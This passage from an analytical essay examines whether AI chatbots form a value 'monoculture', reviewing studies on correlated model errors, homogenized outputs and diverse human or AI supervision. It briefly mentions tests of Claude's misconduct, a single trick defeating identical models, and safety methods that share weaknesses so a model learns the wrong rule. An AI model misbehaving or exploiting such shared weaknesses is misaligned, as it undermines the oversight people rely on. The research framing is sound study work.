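The case against monoculture is also stronger for values than for jobs because a fixed number of people will be hired whatever happens, while a chatbot can give a suitable answer to everybody or to nobody. Hedden and Raghavan concede the point for film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. If three chatbots each fail to suit the values of 20% of users, the share of users whom none of them suits could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on whether they fail the same people.

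Users also have an option that job applicants lack. They can tell a chatbot what they care about and get a different answer.

### People whose values no product serves

The first alleged harm is that some people will find no AI product that reflects their values. This would happen only if every product's default answers were a poor fit for the same people, instructing the models differently didn't fix the problem, and no company found it worthwhile to serve these people.

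The first two premises have some support. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, models' English answers mostly leaned the same way, while people's preferences varied widely. How far current models agree beyond what one should expect is a separate question.

The premise about instructions is the weakest. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models trained hard towards one side could usually still argue for the other in their own words when told to. A user who wants religious comfort can probably get it by asking. The harm is more plausible for people who don't know a different answer is available, and for those who can't change the instructions, such as pupils using a tutoring program their school set up.

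Competition might lead a company to serve a large neglected group. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if every firm relies on one algorithm, a rival can profit by finding the good candidates it overlooks, and a company could likewise build a chatbot for people other companies ignore. Small groups are less likely to attract such a company, and they are easy to leave out of training data by accident. If a group makes up 1% of the population, 40 randomly chosen judges have a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of including none of its members, and 400 judges have a 2% chance.

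Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, use the same calculation to show how every model trained on a shared dataset can reject the same qualified people while remaining accurate overall. They distinguish errors due to the data from errors due to randomness in training. Training several models on the same data with different random choices can help with errors due to randomness, because some of the models may get the answer right, but it can't help if the data contain no evidence about the group. By the same reasoning, having three companies each train a model on the same pool of judges doesn't help a group missing from that pool. Adding a few members of the group to the pool might not be enough either, since standard training tends to favour the majority's view.

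### A moral error that no system disputes

The second alleged harm is that similar models would all repeat the same moral error, and no dissenting model would draw attention to it. Even a view that nearly everyone shares can be wrong, as the once wide acceptance of child labour shows. Someone who doubts that there are moral truths can still accept a version of this worry by counting as an error any view that people would abandon after hearing the objections to it.

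Suppose three models each give a wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no moral questions. If their errors are independent, then when the first model is wrong, at least one of the other two disagrees with it 99% of the time. If the models are identical, they never disagree. Even with independent errors, disagreement doesn't reliably show that the first model is wrong. When it is right, at least one of the others still disagrees with it 19% of the time, so only about 37% of its disputed answers are wrong. People can use disagreement to choose which answers to examine, but they still have to examine them to find the errors.

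Forecasting provides some evidence about shared errors because forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By a standard formula, averaging three forecasters with errors this correlated reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones (Spiro's own figure is 1.3).

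The correlation overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts are compared with the same outcomes. The study compares the models' 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be comparable. Models that make similar errors about events also needn't make similar errors about right and wrong.

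A lack of variety could also prevent people from gathering the evidence that would expose an error. Hedden and Raghavan consider people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has bad luck early on, everyone who sees its record abandons it and never learns that it was better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a society with one shared record more often fails to identify the better option than one split into groups with separate records. If every chatbot recommended the same way to raise children or care for ageing parents, families might similarly stop trying the alternatives.

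They also explain that the effect may be weak in practice because companies deliberately experiment, people's tastes differ, and even a few people who ignore the recommendations can generate the missing evidence. The moral case has a further difficulty, because people don't all judge the results of a way of life in the same way.

The argument also leaves out human dissent. Churches, newspapers, philosophers and relatives will keep disagreeing with chatbots, and a chatbot can list objections to its own answer if a user asks. The absence of a dissenting model would matter most if people came to rely on AI to find objections for them. A single system can also make errors easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to trace to a single algorithm than to the interaction of many, and a developer who corrects a single system corrects it everywhere. But this advantage depends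 on someone first suspecting the error.

### Influence on what people write and believe

The third alleged harm is that similar chatbots will make their users' values more similar. For that to happen, AI would have to change what people believe as well as what they write, push many people in the same direction, and have lasting effects. The best evidence concerns writing style.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured how much the complexity of writing varied in Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer-science papers. The variation declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, though in the abstracts it had already been declining more slowly. A rise in text that a detector attributed to AI predicted later falls in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in the news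 articles.

In a controlled test, the team then had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Across datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%. The meaning seemed largely intact, since 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Such a score may miss a change of emphasis or a softened conclusion, but the result gives no sign that the models replaced the writers' views.

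Some of the lost variation carried information about values. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the study, computer models were on average six percentage points less accurate at identifying authors' personal characteristics after the rewriting. Words about friends became a weaker sign that the writer valued loyalty, while words about religion remained a sign that the writer valued purity. So AI editing can hide differences in values without removing them, and people who read each other's edited writing could see less disagreement than there is.

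Heavier use of AI may also change the substance of writing. *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, a blog post, quotes an NBC News report on an experiment by teams from Google and several universities. People who relied heavily on language models gave answers that differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used them little or not at all. A change in meaning is closer to a change in values than a change in style is, but people can submit an argument without believing it. If participants chose how much help to take, the heavy users may also have already held weaker opinions. To show that assistants influence people's values, researchers would need to randomly assign users to assistants with different leanings, then collect their opinions without the assistant.

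*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that the risk extends beyond language to people's perspectives and reasoning, but acknowledges that much remains unknown.

Spiro looked for influence on beliefs directly, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were moving towards the truth. Spiro adjusted for this and estimated that the community moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between them, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its results are compatible with no influence or with about three times the estimated influence.

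The design makes the result even less informative about the present. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. The three models used for comparison didn't exist yet, so nobody could have copied them. Metaculus users were also skilled forecasters who outperformed all three models, so they had little reason to defer. The study therefore provides little evidence either way about whether AI influences beliefs. Values also differ from forecasts because no later event will show a user that the chatbot was wrong.

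### Where uniformity helps

Most people would want every model to share some values, such as refusing to help poison someone. When requests are dangerous, shared errors are also safer than independent ones, though they are worse when requests are harmless. Suppose three models each wrongly grant 1% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuse 1% of harmless ones, and that users try all three. If the models' errors are independent, at least one model will grant about 3% of dangerous requests, and all three will refuse only one in a million harmless ones. If the models make identical errors, both rates stay at 1%.

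| Bad outcome | Independent models | Identical models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model grants a dangerous request | 3% | 1% |
| All three refuse a harmless request | 0.0001% | 1% |

A person needs only one model to help with a request, so variety among models benefits people with harmless requests. It also benefits people with dangerous requests, at everyone else's expense. Identical models have a weakness here, since a trick that defeats one defeats them all, but a determined attacker may need to defeat only one.

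Another argument for uniformity is that it makes AI behaviour predictable. Hedden and Raghavan list greater consistency as one of the attractions of algorithmic decisions. If every assistant kept medical confidences and admitted to being an AI, people could rely on this without studying each product's rules. Part of the benefit comes from everyone following the same rule, as with driving on one side of the road.

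These arguments support uniformity only for a short list of rules, and that list could contain a moral error. One group of judges might consider a ban on discussing contraception a basic prohibition, while another might consider the refusal harmful. Uniform conduct also doesn't require a single feedback source. If judges who disagree about religion, family and politics all reject the same request, their agreement is better evidence for a prohibition than the verdict of any one group.

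## Whether today's language models are a monoculture

The risks of monoculture depend partly on how alike current models are. If two models both output 56 for seven times eight, that is no evidence of a monoculture, because any two competent models would agree. Agreement is evidence only if it exceeds what independent models would show, which researchers estimate with a null model. Current models agree more than simple null models predict, but much of the excess can disappear when researchers choose a different null model.

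### Easy questions, hard questions and copies

Suppose two models answer questions that have a right answer, and count as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong. The simplest null model uses only their accuracies, p₁ and p₂:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Two independent models that are each right 75% of the time should therefore agree on 62.5% of questions.

Now suppose that half of the questions are easy, so every model gets them right, and half are hard, so each model has an independent 50% chance. Each model is still right 75% of the time. On average, two models agree on all of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, which is 75% of the total. The simple null model predicts only 62.5% agreement, which leaves an excess of 12.5 percentage points even though the models answer each question independently. The excess disappears with a null model that includes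 difficulty, because it predicts 75% agreement.

Researchers don't know in advance how hard a question is for language models, so they have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. This can hide a monoculture. Suppose ten models are exact copies that all fail the same 25 questions out of 100. Judged by these models alone, 25 questions are impossible and 75 are trivial, so the null model predicts perfect agreement, and the copies agree no more than predicted. If ten unrelated models are added, each answering 75% of both groups of questions correctly, the 25 questions no longer look impossible, and the copies fail together more often than the null model predicts.

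| Models used to estimate difficulty | Predicted agreement between two copies | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies | 100% | 100% |
| Ten copies and ten unrelated models | 72% | 100% |

### Shared wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

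Random choice is a weak null model, because people choose some wrong answers more often than others. If 75% of all mistakes fall on one wrong option and 12.5% on each of the other two, two unrelated people who both err will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time.

Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors. Suppose that 5% of the key is wrong and that models give the true answer to those questions. These questions would account for an eighth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but half of those of a model that scores 90%. Two strong models would then seem to share mistakes on questions that both had answered correctly.

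One pair of models is hard to explain in either way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, correcting for tempting wrong answers. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would coincide by chance. On a scale where 0 is that chance level and 1 is the maximum, pairs scored about 0.14 on average across ten tests. The score was the same for the pairs whose open-ended answers were most similar in meaning as for the least similar pairs, so similarity in meaning is weak evidence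 that models make the same mistakes. Shared patterns in the text were more informative, as measured by how much better a compression program could shorten two models' answers together than separately, after allowing for how often each character occurred. Pairs with the fewest patterns in common scored 0.09 for shared errors, and pairs with the most scored 0.17.

Their null model still used each model's overall error rate to predict how often both would err, so hard questions could account for some of the remaining excess. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty with a formula from educational testing, called item response theory:

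$$P(\text{model } j \text{ is right on item } i) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula could also account for tempting wrong answers. They then measured the correlation between models' remaining errors.

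On data from the same two leaderboards, accounting for difficulty removed much of the excess agreement. Some pairs of models went from a strong positive correlation to a slightly negative one. This may mean either that the models were largely independent or that they were too similar for the method to work, as with the ten copies.

Jo and colleagues showed that this second possibility is realistic. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. Correlations appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same thing happened with 40 random forests, a simple type of model, trained to predict people's incomes.

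Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't show which interpretation is right. The Hugging Face data are more informative because they cover more varied models. Those models formed two clusters, which corresponded to developer and model family rather than to overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture.

A more complicated null model wouldn't necessarily give a more accurate answer. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some null model makes all the language models look independent. In the extreme case, the null model gives each question a hidden type that specifies which language models will fail it. Data alone therefore can't determine the right null model, so researchers have to decide which causes of agreement to exclude.

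Whether to exclude difficulty depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether two companies' training has something in common should exclude it. A patient who asks a second chatbot to check the first one's advice has no reason to, because if both chatbots get the question wrong, the error goes undetected whatever the cause. Difficulty may also result from monoculture, since a question can be hard for every model because the same information is missing from all their training data.

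Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers hiring for the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked applicants at random. Real differences between applicants could explain some of these shared rejections, as with the pymetrics records. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all failed the same person.

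### Similar ideas in open-ended answers

Most questions about values have no answer key, so evidence from open-ended requests may be more relevant. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 such requests from real conversations with chatbots. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each of the 25 answered 100 of the requests 50 times. To compare answers, they converted each one to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is near 1 when the texts are very close in meaning and near 0 when unrelated.

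When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between the answers of two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, their answers seemed to form two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues called this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind".

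In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models. Claude Fable 5 labelled what each response compared time to, which could be several things. Among the original responses, 90% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% anything to do with weaving. Among the new responses, 81% used a river, and there were many less common comparisons. The responses therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters. Time was also an unusually favourable example for showing homogeneity, because it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

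When 90% of responses use a single metaphor, there is little variety, but the long tail of other metaphors shows that the models can produce alternatives. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more original metaphors, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés, the embeddings became more varied. The most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so some of the added variety may have been in wording.

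Their more general criticism concerns the null model. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the similarity between answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they will be more similar than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They identified different ideas in two ways:

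| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Same request, different ideas according to an AI labeller | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas according to a clustering program | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs in the original study | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. But pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

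The 61% comes from pairs of answers by the same model, so this excess is mainly evidence of repetition within models. The evidence for similarity between models is weaker. The average similarity between models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about the same as the median of 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas.

Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that they came from about eight different models on average. If every model had a distinct style, all 50 might come from one model. If the models were indistinguishable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 models. But nobody has measured how many people the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 independent people had each answered 50 times.

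Comparisons with people could provide a better null model. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, so models may use it often because people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the responses because they suspected AI had written most of them. Even with genuine answers, researchers need to measure agreement the same way in both groups. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) criticizes an earlier study of summaries for using one statistic for agreement among models and another for agreement among people.

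### Shared meaning, different form

A single similarity score also combines what an answer says with how it says it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures to assess the two separately, including sentence-by-sentence matching, vocabulary, length, use of lists, and the ways answers open and close. They first had people rate 90 pairs of answers. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of shared meaning, compared with 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching. Embedding similarity did not correlate significantly with their ratings of shared form.

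The team then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, with at least 30 answers per model to each. For every measure, they calculated

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

Each D is an average distance between two answers. D_within compares answers by one model to the same request, D_between compares answers by different models to the same request, and D_random compares randomly chosen answers to any requests. N is 1 if different models' answers are as close together as one model's own, and 0 if they are as far apart as random ones.

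| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.81 |
| Emotional tone | 0.80 |
| Use of lists | 0.70 |
| Exact wording (BLEU, a measure of shared phrases) | 0.34 |
| Way of opening the answer | 0.12 |
| Way of closing the answer | 0.10 |

Models therefore tend to say similar things in different words. But N partly relies on the weak comparison that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized, because most randomly paired answers respond to different requests. The 0.91 was calculated from distances of 0.895 between randomly paired answers, 0.176 between answers from different models and 0.101 between answers from the same model. Answers from two models were about 74% further apart than two answers from one model, but this difference looks small in N.

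Qiu and colleagues also compared models from five families released in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Individual models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. They moved closer in overall meaning, with the embedding distance between them falling by 10%, but the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by almost as much. The range of one model's answers can therefore narrow while models become less alike. The study used mostly small models and only English requests, so the trend may not hold for the largest chatbots.

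### What the evidence says about values

Kim, Jo, Tieman and their co-authors studied errors, while Jiang, Schaeffer, Qiu and their colleagues studied the content or style of open-ended writing. None of these studies measured values, and two models that both compare time to a river could still disagree about euthanasia. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues did measure values, and most models' English answers leaned the same way.

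Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found even closer agreement. They turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects such as work, money and family, into 15,000 questions. Each question offered four actions that expressed different values from Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, such as security, power and benevolence. A model's profile was how often it chose each value. Among five American and five Chinese models, every pair of profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00. Correlations between pairs of people in a group of 47 from the United States ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

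Part of this contrast comes from the difference in the amount of data. Each person answered about 107 questions, which leaves a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points on a value chosen 10% of the time, so even people with identical values would have had noticeably different profiles. For a model that answered all 15,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.2 points.

The average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models' average. Some of the actions may have been better advice, which most sensible advisers would have chosen whatever their values. GPT-4o and a Qwen model wrote all the actions, and the ones meant to express power or tradition may have been less appealing. Alternatively, the models may have learned the priorities of a typical person. In that case they would represent people's average well but their variety badly, much like a model whose default has collapsed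 onto the majority's view.

Similar profiles also don't show that models make the same choices. Two models could each favour benevolence in 20% of cases, but in different situations. To test for a monoculture of values, researchers could compare the models' choices question by question, using a null model that accounts for how attractive each action is to people with different values.

### What makes models alike

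Even if models do share values, a shared feedback source is only one possible cause. They could also have learned from the same pretraining data, or through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Or they could agree because they have all found the right answer. These explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shared feedback | Models with different pretraining become more alike when the same judges train them, and less alike when different judges do |
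| Shared pretraining data | Base models are already alike, and changing the judges makes little difference |
| Distillation | A model resembles its particular teacher, even in arbitrary habits |
| Correct convergence | Models agree more as they improve, but share wrong answers no more than a good null model predicts |

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that variety falls sharply after pretraining. They compared human reviews of 742 books on Goodreads with reviews written by language models, and used a classifier to score how positive each review was. The table shows the share of books whose reviews had an average score above 0.95 out of 1.

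| Source of the reviews | Books with almost entirely positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, pretrained only | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat (trained on human feedback) | 82.1% |

The pretrained model was close to the human reviewers, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the narrowing. The figures don't isolate the effect of human feedback either. Vicuna is a separate model, not an earlier stage of Llama 2 Chat, and its developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. Its reviews may have been positive partly because ChatGPT's were, which would be an effect of distillation. Sentiment is also closer to a habit of politeness than to a moral value, though a chatbot that praises every book obscures real disagreement.

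Wu and colleagues also tested computer programs, where less variety can be an improvement. GPT-4 and Claude 3 used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers did, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct and ran more efficiently. Some of this similarity probably comes from converging on correct solutions. That can't explain the uniformly positive book reviews, because readers had disagreed about the books and there is no objective way to decide who was right.

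Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training mostly reveals preferences that a model learned in pretraining. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics in the test. The model still settled on favourite comparisons for four of the five topics, including time. Adding one example of a favourite comparison made it much more common, at 48% to 92% of answers depending on the topic. But one example of an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had almost no effect.

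In Fortier and colleagues' experiment, five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to a model, so their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Commercial post-training uses far more data. The results better support the claim that unusual answers need more training than familiar ones, which the formula for preference optimization also implies. The experiment tested metaphors, and a model's moral views might be easier or harder to change.

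Fortier and colleagues also found that Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were each already repetitive after supervised fine-tuning, and that preference optimization made them only slightly more so. Qiu and colleagues measured the embedding distance between models from the same two training pipelines and found that it fell from 0.25 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.17 after preference optimization. So one model's repetitiveness may come mostly from earlier stages, while preference training makes different models more alike. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have different base models, so shared pretraining data can't by itself explain why they moved closer at that stage. But both come from the Allen Institute for AI, and similar prompts or training methods could have brought them closer, as similar judgments could.

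Distillation is easiest to establish when outsiders know which model was the teacher, as with the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up from its Qwen teachers. Outsiders usually don't know this for commercial models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or text written by other models could explain the similarities they found, but they didn't test either explanation.

Researchers could separate these causes by training several base models with several groups of judges, using candidate answers written by people so that no AI teacher is involved. They could then compare the models' values on subjects the judges never saw. If models that shared only their judges were more alike than models that shared nothing, feedback would be a cause. If models that shared only their pretraining were just as alike, changing the judges wouldn't be enough to restore variety. Christian and colleagues ran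 a small version of this experiment with reward models, and the base model's influence persisted whichever collection of human comparisons they used. A stronger test would use groups of judges whose values are known to conflict.

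## Arguments for and against deliberately diverse supervision

If a single feedback source can spread its values through a model, an obvious remedy is to vary the supervision. A developer can vary four things:

- people, by recruiting raters with different backgrounds and outlooks
- domains, by collecting judgments on many kinds of task
- instruments, by using several base models or AI judges
- written principles, by drawing on specifications from different authors or traditions

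Different kinds of diversity in supervision are easy to confuse, and an argument for one may not support another. Hiring raters in fifty countries to compare summaries under one set of instructions varies only the people, while asking one philosopher to judge answers on every subject varies only the domains.

### Independent mistakes

The argument from error says that varied judges produce more accurate feedback because their mistakes cancel. It has three premises:

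1. The question has a right answer, and each judge is more likely than not to find it.
2. The judges' mistakes are at least partly independent.
3. The developer combines the judgments in a way that lets mistakes cancel.

The classic form of the argument for diverse supervision is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each of 101 independent judges is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a common prejudice makes each judge right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

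Independence is a matter of degree. Suppose that n judges' errors have the same variance, σ², and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For fully independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number, so the effective number of judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Judges | Effective number, ρ = 0.2 | Effective number, ρ = 0.05 |
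|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 19.6 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 in the middle column and 20 in the last. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.05 therefore have a higher effective number than a thousand with a correlation of 0.2. A developer with a large pool gains little by enlarging it and much more by finding people who make different mistakes.

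AI judges currently provide little independence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for simulated judges with independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent judges.

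Panels of ten people did about twice as well, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8 on three datasets. This comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators. If nine models share a defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence, the method counts them all as making the same mistake.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers, which is closer to how developers collect feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on a general test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones raised this effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the enlarged panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for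 the three leading judges alone, probably because the small models were much less accurate. On 300 comparisons about safety, where the accuracy gap was small, the mixed panel did best. More independent judges are therefore worth adding only if they are also reasonably accurate.

An average correlation can also hide a group of judges who make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues relabelled up to 20% of one dataset so that judges with a similar bias towards answers in a certain position would be wrong on the same items. The majority's decisions became less reliable, yet the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

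The same reasoning applies to whole methods of supervision. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions that could make them fail. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization (in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model) shared nearly all their weaknesses. All three work badly if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, and all three depend on the model generalizing from its training as intended. So a model could still learn the wrong rule even if a developer adds AI judges to human ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It relies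 on reasoning rather than measurement, and knowing which weaknesses the techniques share isn't enough to tell how often they would fail together.

Like the theorem about hiring, the jury theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, and contested questions about values may not have one. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, add that people often call for public input because they doubt that such an answer exists, or that anyone could identify it. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the public to specialists, since it could apply to a large panel of ethicists too.

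The argument from error therefore works best for questions such as whether a dosage is correct. It supports varying the people and instruments, but only as far as this makes their errors less correlated. It doesn't support varying the domains, because a judge who overrates confident answers in medicine will probably overrate them in law too.

### Comparisons that separate features

Several scoring rules can fit the same judgments, and the argument from coverage is that judgments from more domains would help a model learn the right one. This argument holds only if judgments in one domain fail to separate important features, judgments in other domains would separate them, and the model then applies the right rule in domains nobody judged.

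The earlier example of caution and deference shows how this works. The medical comparisons fixed only the sum of the two weights, at 2. Now suppose the developer also asks judges about the career question, where answer P was cautious but not deferential and answer Q was deferential but not cautious. The difference between their scores is the weight on caution minus the weight on deference. If judges prefer P 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula puts that difference at 1, so

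$$w_c + w_d = 2, \qquad w_c - w_d = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_c = 1.5,\; w_d = 0.5$$

Only these weights fit both results, so it no longer matters how strongly the base model represents each feature. The model can now also score answers on a subject that no judge saw. In home repair, for example, one answer might advise leaving a faulty socket alone and another might explain how to rewire it, with neither mentioning an electrician.

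| Weights (caution, deference) | Fits medicine | Fits careers | Home repair: chance of preferring the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Yes | No | 73% |
| (0.2, 1.8) | Yes | No | 55% |
| (3, −1) | Yes | No | 95% |
| (1.5, 0.5) | Yes | Yes | 82% |

One added comparison is enough to separate the two features here, if enough judges see it to estimate the 73%. A real model has far more than two features, and separating k of them takes at least k kinds of comparison that differ in independent ways.

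However, the benefit comes from comparisons that separate caution from deference, not from the number of domains. A thousand legal comparisons would add nothing if every cautious answer also recommended a lawyer, while a medical comparison that separated the two would have served as well as the career question. A developer might therefore do better to look for informative comparisons than to collect judgments on as many subjects as possible. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They tried to teach a model the values of groups that its pretraining data represented poorly. Human feedback on the questions where the model was least certain of a group's values generalized better than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions.

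The toy calculation also assumes that judges want the same things in every domain. Suppose they want caution about health but boldness about careers, and prefer P only 27% of the time. The equations then give weights of 0.5 for caution and 1.5 for deference, so the reward model represents a preference for bold career advice as a preference for deference in every domain. A more flexible model could learn separate weights for each domain, but then the career judgments would provide no information about preferences in home repair.

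On its alignment research blog, Anthropic reports some practical support for coverage. A diverse set of training environments helped reduce Claude's misconduct in tests that differed from its training. Even simple variations helped, such as including descriptions of tools the model didn't need. But the company also trained Claude on documents about its constitution and on carefully written answers to difficult questions, and all three steps contributed. And the tests measured misconduct, which is only one part of a model's values.

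Explanations might partly replace extra comparisons. Anthropic researchers have proposed model spec midtraining, which trains a model on many synthetic documents explaining its specification and the reasons for it, before training it on example answers. In the toy case, a document might explain that seeing a professional matters only as a way of avoiding harm. That could lead the model to favour caution over deference without any new judgments from raters. It would also give the people who write the specification more influence over domains that the raters never judged.

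The argument from coverage is not a reason to recruit more than one judge. A single judge who covered every domain could settle the weights, and her values would then spread more exactly than before. Varying judges and domains together can also confound their effects. If doctors judge the medical answers and entrepreneurs judge the career advice, no one could tell from the data whether a difference comes from the subject or from the judges.

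### A say for the people affected

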